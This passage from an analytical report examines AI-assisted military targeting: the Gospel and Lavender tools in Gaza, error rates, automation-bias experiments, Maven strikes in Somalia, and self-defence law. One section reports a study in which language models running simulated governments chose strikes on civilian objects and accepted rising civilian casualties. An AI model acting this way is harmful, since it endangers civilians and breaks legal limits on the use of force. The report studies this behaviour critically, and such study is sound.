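The reports from Gaza go further, with sources describing scores that soon led to bombings. The reports cover three tools. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical targets. Lavender marks people. Where's Daddy tracks people who are already marked and alerts officers when those people enter their family homes.

+972 Magazine described the Gospel in November 2023, drawing on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said it could generate targets "almost automatically", far faster than before, and that the army's files on most potential targets included the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military had said it used AI to select many targets in real time, and that this reduced civilian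 casualties.

Abraham's account of Lavender followed in April 2024. It relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had worked with these tools. Their main claims, mostly about the first weeks, were:

- **Size of the list.** Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior.
- **Errors.** The army knew that about 10% of the markings were wrong.
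- **Review.** Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.
- **Permitted civilian deaths.** The army allowed officers to kill 15 to 20 civilians for each junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander.

The figure of 37,000 was a peak. One source said the number changed constantly with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, which is the threshold problem shown in the table. With a broader definition, the program began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

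In Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, a summary of The Guardian's reporting, one source says that superiors kept shouting at them to bring more targets, and another says that they added nothing as a human beyond a "stamp of approval". Before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would approve it. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical analysis, traces the pressure for more targets to Israel's leadership. After two days the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000.

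Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the means for killing on this scale. The order of events fits that claim, but lists of people explain only part of the bombing. In the first five days, the military classed 1,329 of its 2,687 targets as "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings, which it could find without scoring individuals.

The army could also have spent longer on each name than the reported 20 seconds. At that speed, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the work would take 18,500 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in about seven weeks. That might have seemed too slow to an army in October 2023, but the review time was a choice about staff and tempo. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when they have time, and 20 seconds gives them almost none.

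### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. In the April 2024 *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, they said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of operatives eligible for attack. They also said they used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

A longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently and decide whether the target meets the legal definition. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Inclusion in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target. The IDF also say they assess expected civilian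 harm separately for every strike and never by category.

The two accounts are closer than they sound on some points. A database can hold a score for each person in it, so Lavender could be both a "database" and a "classifier". A very light second check could also formally satisfy a rule against relying on Lavender alone. If the only other step was to listen for a man's voice, an officer could still say that Lavender was not the sole basis.

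The officers' account conflicts with the IDF's, so they cannot both be entirely right. The officers say the army waived the duty to examine the underlying intelligence, while the IDF says the duty is binding. The officers also describe fixed allowances of civilian deaths by rank, but the IDF describes separate assessments, which would rule out such allowances. And if Lavender scored people by their resemblance to known militants, it is hard to see how the IDF's denial of any predictive system could be true.

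The accounts may differ because the IDF describe their written rules and the officers describe what happened. The rules are evidence of what analysts were required to do, but weak evidence of what they did at the height of the bombing. Accountability depends largely on who set the rules aside, and the officers' account suggests that commanders did. An analyst whose commanders had announced that a required check no longer applied is in a different position from one who skipped it on a quiet day.

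### What later reporting added

The IDF discuss both Habsora and Lavender by name, so the tools' existence is no longer in dispute. The newest testimony comes from *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice in September 2026. The title is the army's term for collateral damage, and especially for the number of civilians it expects a strike to kill. In *‘NAZA’*, an essay on the film, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One had cleared attacks on homes after listening to the families inside. The directors add that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be there.

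There is more testimony now than in 2024, but it isn't fully independent confirmation, because the directors had already used some of the interviews in earlier articles. The Guardian's 2024 story wasn't a separate check either, since +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the paper (Fortune, 2024). Still, several officers gave compatible accounts, which is meaningful evidence, particularly as some of them were proud of their work and had no obvious reason to make the army look worse.

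According to the Catalan newspaper Ara, a soldier in the film also says that Lavender compiled a list of 60,000 to 70,000 telephones supposedly linked to Hamas. This figure counts phones, so it does not contradict the 37,000 people reported earlier. If both figures are right and describe the same period, the average suspect had nearly two phones on the list. But the figures may just as well come from different dates or different thresholds.

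Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, objects that the film mistakes one part of the targeting chain for the whole. On this view, intelligence and estimates of civilian deaths were inputs to decisions that others made. The objection has some force, because an intelligence officer may not know why a commander approved or rejected a strike, or how many proposals went no further. It is a weaker answer to the claims about review, because intelligence officers did the reviewing. The army had no detailed rebuttal at first. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, officials had still not seen the film a week after the premiere, though the chief of staff had already called it an attack on the state.

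In *Gaza*, a briefing on the Israeli military's digital tools, Human Rights Watch found it impossible to document when and where the army used them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI, a British defence think tank, judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence suggested the purpose was speed more than accuracy, but that nobody could fully test the reports without access to the systems. It is not publicly known how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how many of those attacked were civilians.

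### What a 10% error rate could mean

The reported error rate of 10% could describe quite different systems. In the example with 30,000 fighters, a program that wrongly marked 10% of civilians would list 97,000 of them. Even if it also found 90% of the fighters, only about 22% of the people it listed would be fighters. If the 10% instead refers to fighters the program missed, ther​ate doesn't show how many civilians it wrongly marked, which could be almost none or a great many.

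The Lavender figure seems to measure precision. According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wider use of the list. Sampling the marked people was sensible because the result already reflects the base rate. If the 90% rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no such affiliation.

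There is reason to doubt that the 90% result held. The sample tested the program at one threshold, and the sources say the army kept changing the threshold. As the table showed, a looser threshold adds names that are much less likely to be correct than average, so a 90% result from a strict list would not carry over to a longer one. Random error is a smaller concern, since for a sample of 400 it would be only about three percentage points either way.

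The checkers probably had no independent proof of who was a fighter, only the army's intelligence files. If they consulted the same phone records and informants' reports used to produce the score, they would have tended to repeat its mistakes. A better test would have used information that had not been given to the program, such as captured membership lists.

The result also depends on how the check defined a correct identification. It reportedly counted affiliation with Hamas as correct, but the IDF's own legal standard is membership of an armed group or direct participation in hostilities. Suppose, using an invented proportion, that one in five of the people who passed were police officers or civil defence workers with no part in the fighting. About 26,600 of the 37,000 would then be fighters, a precision of 72%, with no change in the program or the sample.

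A correct listing also does not guarantee that a strike hits the right person. The phone must still be with its owner, and the owner must still be at home when the bomb lands. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the other, and 90% of the people listed were fighters, about 73% of strikes would hit the intended fighter. In the rest, the army would have bombed a home without the fighter whose presence was supposed to justify killing the people inside.

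## How well people check AI recommendations, in experiments and in the field

If reviewers caught most of a program's mistakes, even a list with thousands of civilians on it would lead to few wrongful strikes. Armed forces rely on such checking when they answer criticism of their software by pointing to the person who approves each attack. In a post on X on 11 March 2026, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026), Admiral Cooper wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Both statements can be true, but it matters whether the software saves time on paperwork or on the decision itself.

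Evidence on how well people catch a program's errors is limited. Most of it comes from experiments with civilians, and with the little from real operations, researchers cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to see the sources and how old they are. The analyst in the cold store case had a score and a translated sentence. To test either, the analyst would have needed the driver's original message, the phone's movements and the dates of both. A summary written by a second program from the same data would have added nothing. In the Minab case, an analyst who opened the underlying images and compared them with a recent one would have had a good chance of seeing the playground.

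The reviewer also needs more time than it takes to read the file, because most of the useful checks involve something outside it, such as calling a linguist or requesting a new image. If a check takes an hour and the decision is due in five minutes, the reviewer can only judge whether the file is internally consistent.

Time to review a recommendation is more useful when reviewers know how the system tends to go wrong. Reviewers who hear that a program is 90% accurate learn roughly how many errors to expect but not where to look. If they also know that the program often flags people who have inherited a militant's phone, they will start by checking who has the phone now. Without that knowledge, people fall back on whatever check is quick. Lavender's users described listening for a man's voice, which would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a fighter's brother.

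Finally, the reviewer must be free to reject a target or to say "not yet", which is often the right answer. An analyst whose superiors are pressing for more targets can formally reject one, but will soon learn to do so rarely. A refusal must also have some effect. The warnings about old intelligence before the Iran war had none because senior commanders reportedly bypassed them.

Adding reviewers may catch few extra errors if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, leaving 30. A second, equally skilled reviewer working independently from other evidence would cut that number to nine. But if both read the same summary, the second will tend to miss the same errors as the first, and the number could stay close to 30. A file signed by three reviewers may therefore have been checked little better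 than a file signed by one.

### How much time reviewers have

One of the best-known figures for the speed of AI-assisted targeting, 1,000 an hour, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps adopted Maven. The figure was a goal, not a measured rate, and it referred to "tactical decisions". Army Times quoted the passage correctly, but its headline, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, replaced "decisions" with "targets". Choosing a munition for an approved target, or the unit that will fire it, is presumably also a tactical decision, so 1,000 decisions could involve far fewer than 1,000 targets.

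The same study is the source of the claim that Maven let about 20 people do the work of 2,000. The corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison covers output per person and doesn't measure how often either team chose the wrong target.

Another claim, of unclear origin, is that US forces hit 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. That number may be a count of munitions, since strikes often use several on one target, and it is well above the Wall Street Journal's count of more than 3,000 targets in the first days. The table compares the 5,000 figure, unadjusted, with two other rates.

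| Pace | Targets per hour | Time per target with 20 reviewers on duty | Reviewers on duty needed for 30 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours (targets reportedly suggested by Claude on the first day) | 42 | 29 minutes | 21 |
| 5,000 in 96 hours | 52 | 23 minutes | 26 |
| 1,000 an hour (the ambition, if every decision were a target) | 1,000 | 72 seconds | 500 |

At the rates reported for Iran, 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would have had more than 20 minutes for each target, which is enough to compare two satellite images. The number of strikes alone therefore does not show that nobody had time to check the targets. But keeping 20 reviewers on duty would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts. If there were only 20 in total, fewer than seven would be on duty at a time, and each target would get less than eight minutes at the higher reported rate. How many people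 reviewed targets for the Iran campaign is not public.

An hourly average also poorly describes the first day of a planned war, because staff can review fixed targets, such as the Minab site, weeks in advance.

At 1,000 targets an hour, each of the 20 reviewers would have 72 seconds per target. A force that wanted to spend half an hour on each target would need 500 reviewers on duty, or 1,500 to cover a full day, which would reverse most of the reduction from 2,000 staff to 20. A force could keep up this pace with careful human review only if most of the 1,000 decisions did not need that review.

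*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Maven can speed up targeting without a loss of quality, partly because users can check the labels its AI puts on images. This is plausible for part of the process. According to Probasco, before Maven, staff collected data, sought permission and matched munitions to targets by hand, which left plenty of room for mistakes. Software that takes over clerical work can leave staff as much time for judgement as before, or more. But commanders can also use the saved time to process more targets, and in Iran and Gaza they were under pressure from above to do so.

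### Experiments on trust in AI advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm, as when an analyst assumes that a site without a warning has no school on it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice when it deserves trust.

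Relying too much on automated systems and relying too little on them have both killed people in air defence. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these deaths to a mixture of machine error and an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

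*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports the experiments closest in theme to a targeting decision, two studies with more than 500 people in total. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say which group one of the images belonged to after the mark had gone. A robot gave advice, which was in fact random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgement in most cases. Their accuracy fell from around 70% to around 50%, no better than chance.

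These results are striking because the researchers told participants that mistakes would kill innocent people, and the participants seem to have taken the task seriously. But participants couldn't look at the image again. People who are unsure of their memory have some reason to listen to a second opinion, and nothing in the task showed that this one was worthless. An intelligence analyst can in principle go back to the source, so the results apply best to reviewers who can't, such as the cold store analyst with the untranslatable message.

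Horowitz and Kahn's own experiment was much larger, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

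Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answer 23% of the time. The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI in general, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

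Changing an answer was not always a mistake, however, because the advice was often right. Most participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. It makes sense for people who do little better than guessing to take advice from a tested system. The curve measures how much AI advice influenced people, and only indirectly whether they trusted it too much.

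Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or under and had attended university. This time they counted errors, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Cadets were less than half as likely to do so, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

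The 9% probably understates the problem. It appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong about half the time, and civilians got about half of their practice rounds right, so wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer in only about a quarter of those rounds. By this rough estimate, civilians abandoned a right answer about a third of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it. For cadets, who got 77% of their practice rounds right, the same calculation gives about one time in eight at most.

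Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when told that the adviser, whether an AI or a person, was thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues see this sensible behaviour as a sign that military education can teach people to trust AI about as much as it deserves. Comparing the cadets with the public doesn't show that education had this effect, though it may have. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, so they had less need of advice. The public survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and more than half of the cadets invited to take part did not complete the survey. Kahn and colleagues leave the cause open. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military at present.

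Cadets are not yet serving officers either, and behavioural research on military users is still limited. Three differences between the laboratory and an operations room seem especially important.

In these experiments, participants gave their own answer before they learned what the AI recommended. A reviewer who opens a target package sees the recommendation first, usually with supporting evidence and a place in a queue. It is harder to form an independent view of a building after reading that it is a supply depot, so the experiments may underestimate the bias. A simple safeguard would be to have an analyst classify the site before seeing the system's label.

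Errors were also far more common than they would be in a system an army had chosen to use. Someone who sees bad advice in every second round has much more reason to stay alert than a reviewer who has approved 200 correct targets in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate program may therefore make fewer errors while its users miss a larger share of them.

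Other features of real operations could make people more careful. Reviewers may have minutes instead of seconds, as well as colleagues and a legal adviser to consult, and they know that the people on the screen are real. But they may also be tired, under fire or short of approved targets, which could make them less careful. The experiments don't show which of these influences is stronger, but they do suggest that people resist wrong advice better when they can see the evidence and are good at the task. A commander can arrange for both.

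### Language models that choose targets

The burden on a reviewer depends on what the software proposes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested how three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, would choose targets if they were in charge. The models acted as the governments of invented nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions and chose their actions over several turns.

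All three models attacked civilian objects, which IHL forbids, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall also measured how many simulated civilian casualties the models would accept. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns of the crises to 27.7 in the late ones.

This is weak evidence about any system now in use. The models are several generations old, and Drinkall used them as sold to the public, without the instructions and restrictions that a military version might have. Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions would behave. No human officers played the same scenarios for comparison, so we can't say whether people would have chosen better.

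Two of the findings still matter for human review. Because models differ so much, two staffs with the same rules and the same reviewers could face very different numbers of unlawful proposals just because they bought different software. If a model's proposals get worse late in a crisis, reviewers will see the worse proposals when they are most tired and have already approved many similar ones. An army could test both points on its own system before using it, at little cost.

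### Strikes in Somalia and Iraq

Field data on whether AI changes civilian harm is scarce. The most direct attempt to use it is Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis that Airwars published jointly with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. It compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after Maven's computer vision arrived in Somalia, at the Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. The arrival date, December 2017, comes from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

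The figures, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), are these:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

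Even the rise in the share of harmful strikes is uncertain. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Several other changes could explain the rise in harm. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The looser rules applied for all of the later period but only for the last nine months of the earlier one. Shabibi also mentions that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private contractors.

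US Africa Command officials said the number of strikes was growing because Somali forces had become more capable and were finding more targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The command counted 35 strikes in 2017, almost all of which must have come before Maven arrived, and 47 in 2018.

The records may not be fully comparable. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that much of the information on strikes before 2019 came originally from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The source of the data therefore changed in the middle of the later period, and a more thorough search for reports would by itself have increased the number of recorded deaths.

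Maven could have contributed by finding more targets, which was its purpose, and the larger number of strikes is consistent with that. It could also have misidentified people or vehicles. Manson reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain, and at times less than 10%. But those figures don't refer to Somalia, and the models may have worked better there because Maven's developers had trained them on Somali footage.

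The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi accepts that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of strikes. The Somali figures do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion holds, but a comparison this rough could also easily have missed a moderate benefit. Palantir responded to the analysis by saying that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures.

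The role of AI in a single death can be just as hard to establish. On 2 February 2024 US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, in retaliation for a drone attack that killed three American soldiers in Jordan. One of the strikes in Iraq killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for the operation, and that a person checked the result of every step that involved AI.

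This makes al-Rawi one of the few named civilians whose death the public can connect to an operation in which the US military has acknowledged using AI to find targets. The connection is loose, because Moore's description of the operation as a whole doesn't establish whether software marked the place where al-Rawi died or whether that place was already on a list. A civilian can also die near a correctly identified target, and a better check of the target's identity wouldn't prevent that. If Moore's description is right, a reviewer could have answered these questions, and an investigator would need to know what that person saw and for how long.

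### The case that AI reduces civilian harm

People have made terrible targeting errors without AI. The Vincennes crew made theirs despite having a correct identification, and the planners who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade relied on an old map. A program doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can compare every site on a list with recent images, which no staff has time to do by hand. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, concentrates on the risks but accepts that such tools can in some cases help prevent violations of IHL. She cites a 2022 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, in which Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski proposed uses such as warning a crew when civilians have entered the target area.

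People prone to automation bias can still make fewer errors with an AI than without one if the AI is more accurate than they are. Suppose a system recognises aircraft correctly 95% of the time. A cadet who is right 77% of the time, as in the West Point practice rounds, would make 23 errors in 100 cases working alone and five by always following the system. The experiments could not show this benefit because their AI was designed to be wrong half the time. When the task is narrow and the developers have tested the system in realistic conditions, a reviewer who often overrides it may do more harm than one who never does.

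The argument is strongest for software that looks for reasons not to strike. If such a program wrongly reports a school, an analyst may lose a few minutes or miss a target, whereas the same kind of error by a program that proposes targets may lead to a strike on a school. Over-trust is also less dangerous with software that warns against strikes, because a reviewer who accepts every warning will mostly err towards restraint. But the reviewer may stop looking when the program finds nothing.

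There is no good evidence yet that armed forces have obtained these benefits in practice. The Center for Naval Analyses report concerns what AI could do. The Israeli military has said that its use of AI reduced civilian casualties, and Palantir says that Maven protects civilians, but neither has published data that would let outsiders test these claims. It is reasonable to think that AI can reduce civilian harm, but present evidence gives no good reason to assume that it has.

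The effect could also depend on what is counted. If AI halved the number of civilians killed per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Supporters who cited more precise targeting and critics who cited more civilian deaths would both be accurate.

### Data that would settle the question

An armed force could test how well its reviewers work without waiting for a mistaken strike. It could slip files with known errors into the normal queue, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, count how many the reviewers caught, and then remove the rest. This is a better test than the rejection rate, because a unit that rejects only 1% of proposals may be careless or may have very good software. The force could also vary the conditions, by giving some reviewers ten minutes and others two, or by hiding the system's score from half of them until they had made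 their own assessment.

To learn whether AI changes civilian harm, researchers would need a record for each strike that showed:

- whether software found the target, ranked it, or only summarised its file
- which sources the reviewer opened, how old they were, and how long the review took
- whether anyone objected, and who overruled them
- how many civilians the force expected to kill, and how many an investigation later found it had killed
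- the rules of engagement that applied at the time

In Somalia, the rules changed nine months before the software arrived, so a before-and-after comparison could confuse the effects of the two. A fair comparison would match strikes with and without AI that took place under the same rules, in similar terrain and against similar targets. If a force introduced the software in some units before others, the units still waiting would provide a comparison group.

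Researchers would also need about 600 strikes in each group to distinguish reliably between a harm rate of one in seven and one in five. Airwars' archived count for Somalia lists 302 declared US actions since 2007. The war with Iran involved several times that many strikes, so the US military probably has enough cases, though not necessarily enough comparable ones.

Outsiders now get less of this information. In 2025, US Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments. By the end of November 2026, it had announced at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia that year, a record, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

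## When self-defence permits a strike on incomplete evidence

The United States has justified significant strikes in Somalia and Syria as self-defence, according to Gaston's *When Looks Could Kill* (2017), a study of how four armies used the idea in Afghanistan. The term covers two different claims. A state claims self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter when it uses force against or inside another state. A unit that sees a hostile act, or signs that one is coming, claims it under its rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire. Both claims can allow force before anyone is certain of an attack, and software can supply part of the evidence.

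### What a state must show

Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law adds two conditions, necessity and proportionality. Necessity means that the state has no reasonable alternative to force. It need not have tried every peaceful option, but it must have good reason to expect that the untried ones would fail. Proportionality limits the force to what defence requires. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) reports that most scholars judge the response against the aim of stopping the attack rather than the size of the attack.

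The classic wording of the test for self-defence dates from 1841, when Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He was responding to an 1837 raid in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the Caroline, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada.

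The International Court of Justice has applied the conditions strictly. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it held that only force of serious scale and effects counts as an armed attack, and that arming another country's rebels does not. The United States had claimed to be defending El Salvador, but the court found the US measures unnecessary because they began months after the Salvadoran government had beaten back the rebels' main offensive.

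The Oil Platforms judgment of 2003 shows how much proof the court can demand. US forces had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, the second time after a mine badly damaged an American warship. The United States had to prove that Iran laid the mine. It cited matches between Iranian stock and the serial numbers of other mines in the area, but the court found these suggestive, not conclusive. The court also found the wider US operation, which destroyed two Iranian frigates, disproportionate to a mining that killed nobody. It applied this standard of proof to an attack that had already happened and left physical evidence, whereas a state that strikes first has to prove that an attack is coming.

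### How close an attack must be

Governments and scholars disagree about whether a state may strike first at all and, if so, how early. Each position requires different evidence:

| Reading | When force becomes lawful | What the state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| No anticipation | Once an attack has begun | That an attack is under way, and who launched it |
| Strict imminence | Just before an attack that nothing else can stop | A particular attack, so close that there is no time for alternatives |
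| Last window | At the last good chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is some way off | That the enemy intends to attack, and that waiting would make defence fail |
| Broad imminence | When the likelihood and gravity of an attack, the enemy's record and the lack of later chances justify it together | A reasonable basis for expecting an attack, though its time and place may be unknown |
| Prevention | Before a danger has taken definite form | That the enemy is hostile and has, or may get, the means to attack |

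The British scholar Ian Brownlie defended the first position, arguing that Article 51 requires an attack to occur. Roscini considers any right to strike first debatable and would accept it only under a strict requirement of imminence. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, favours the "last window" test in that field. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that this test is not the law.

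The United States, Britain and Australia have endorsed versions of broad imminence. An important early statement is a 2011 US Justice Department white paper on killing American citizens who were senior leaders of al-Qaeda or an allied group. Under the paper's test, officials did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. If a leader had recently taken part in activities that posed an imminent threat, and nothing suggested they had stopped, officials could treat the threat as continuing. In practice, a lack of new information could count in favour of a strike.

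Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, published somewhat more demanding principles in 2012. They list factors to weigh, including the probability of an attack, its likely scale, any pattern of earlier attacks and the chance of acting later with less harm to others. A state may act without knowing where an attack will come or what form it will take, but it needs a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that one is imminent.

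Both texts concern armed groups, which can prepare a bombing in a rented flat. A state's preparations for war are usually easier to see, so the case for striking a state without specific evidence is weaker.

Few governments openly claim a right to use preventive force. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the United States joined the Security Council in condemning the attack, arguing that another state's capacity to do harm was not a sufficient reason to use force. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 came close to the opposite view.

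### Strikes in a state that did not attack

States also disagree about whether a victim state may strike an armed group based in a country that has not itself attacked anyone. The United States and several allies hold that it may do so without the host's consent if the host is "unable or unwilling" to stop the group. The US government used this argument in 2014 to justify its strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Bethlehem's principles and the 2011 white paper both accept it. Mexico and Brazil have criticised it, and Syria and Iran reject it. They see it as an exception to the ban on force that the Charter does not contain.

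The doctrine requires evidence about the host state as well as the armed group. If the host refuses a request to act against a known camp, that is fairly good evidence that it is unwilling. An intelligence agency's private judgement is much weaker evidence because the host has no chance to answer it. Roscini argues that even if a state accepts the doctrine, proportionality limits its strikes to the group and excludes the host's own forces and infrastructure.

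### What a risk score can prove

Suppose a program uses troop movements, fuel purchases and the tone of official speeches to estimate a 90% chance that a neighbouring state will attack within six months. It identifies no target, date or plan. Under the strict view of imminence, the score does very little to justify a strike, since six months leaves time for diplomacy. Under the broad view, probability is one of the listed factors, so a government could offer the score as its "objective basis". Such software would therefore be most useful to governments that already hold the broad view.

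Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, foresaw this use and gave several reasons for caution. Such programs learn from past cases, but there have been few recognised armed attacks since 1945, and they differ so much that one may not help predict the next. Governments also bluff. When Iraq moved troops towards Kuwait later in the 1990s, a program trained on its 1990 invasion might have wrongly predicted another. An enemy could also plant false signals to provoke a strike on a third country.

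A rare event is hard to predict even with a good program, for the same reason that lists of suspected fighters contain so many false positives. Suppose ten out of 1,000 months of serious tension between pairs of states end in an attack. A program that catches nine of the ten and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other months will raise about 59 alarms. Only nine, or 15%, will come before a real attack. A minister who hears that the program "detects 90% of attacks" could easily take an alarm to mean that an attack is 90% likely.

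The government's own behaviour may also raise the score. If the government mobilises because of an alarm, the neighbour will probably mobilise too, and the program will count those movements as further signs of an attack.

Prediction is more promising where attacks are frequent. *Raven Sentry* describes an American tool that predicted where attacks in Afghanistan would occur. Insurgents there attacked often enough to supply many examples. A commander could also respond to a warning defensively, by reinforcing a post, which is much safer than attacking.

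Deeks and colleagues suggest that a program should show the information behind its estimate, such as the satellite images and the state's past behaviour in similar crises. Officials could then check the images and add what they know from elsewhere. This is sensible, but it leaves the score with little legal significance. Images of missiles being fuelled are themselves the evidence of imminence, and a high score doesn't turn images of a routine exercise into such evidence.

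Roscini accepts that AI may help identify incoming attacks but doubts that programmers could translate necessity into code. A state has to judge whether talks, sanctions or other measures could work, which depends partly on what it is willing to offer. It cannot determine this from a forecast that an attack is likely "if nothing changes".

### The justification for the 2026 Iran war

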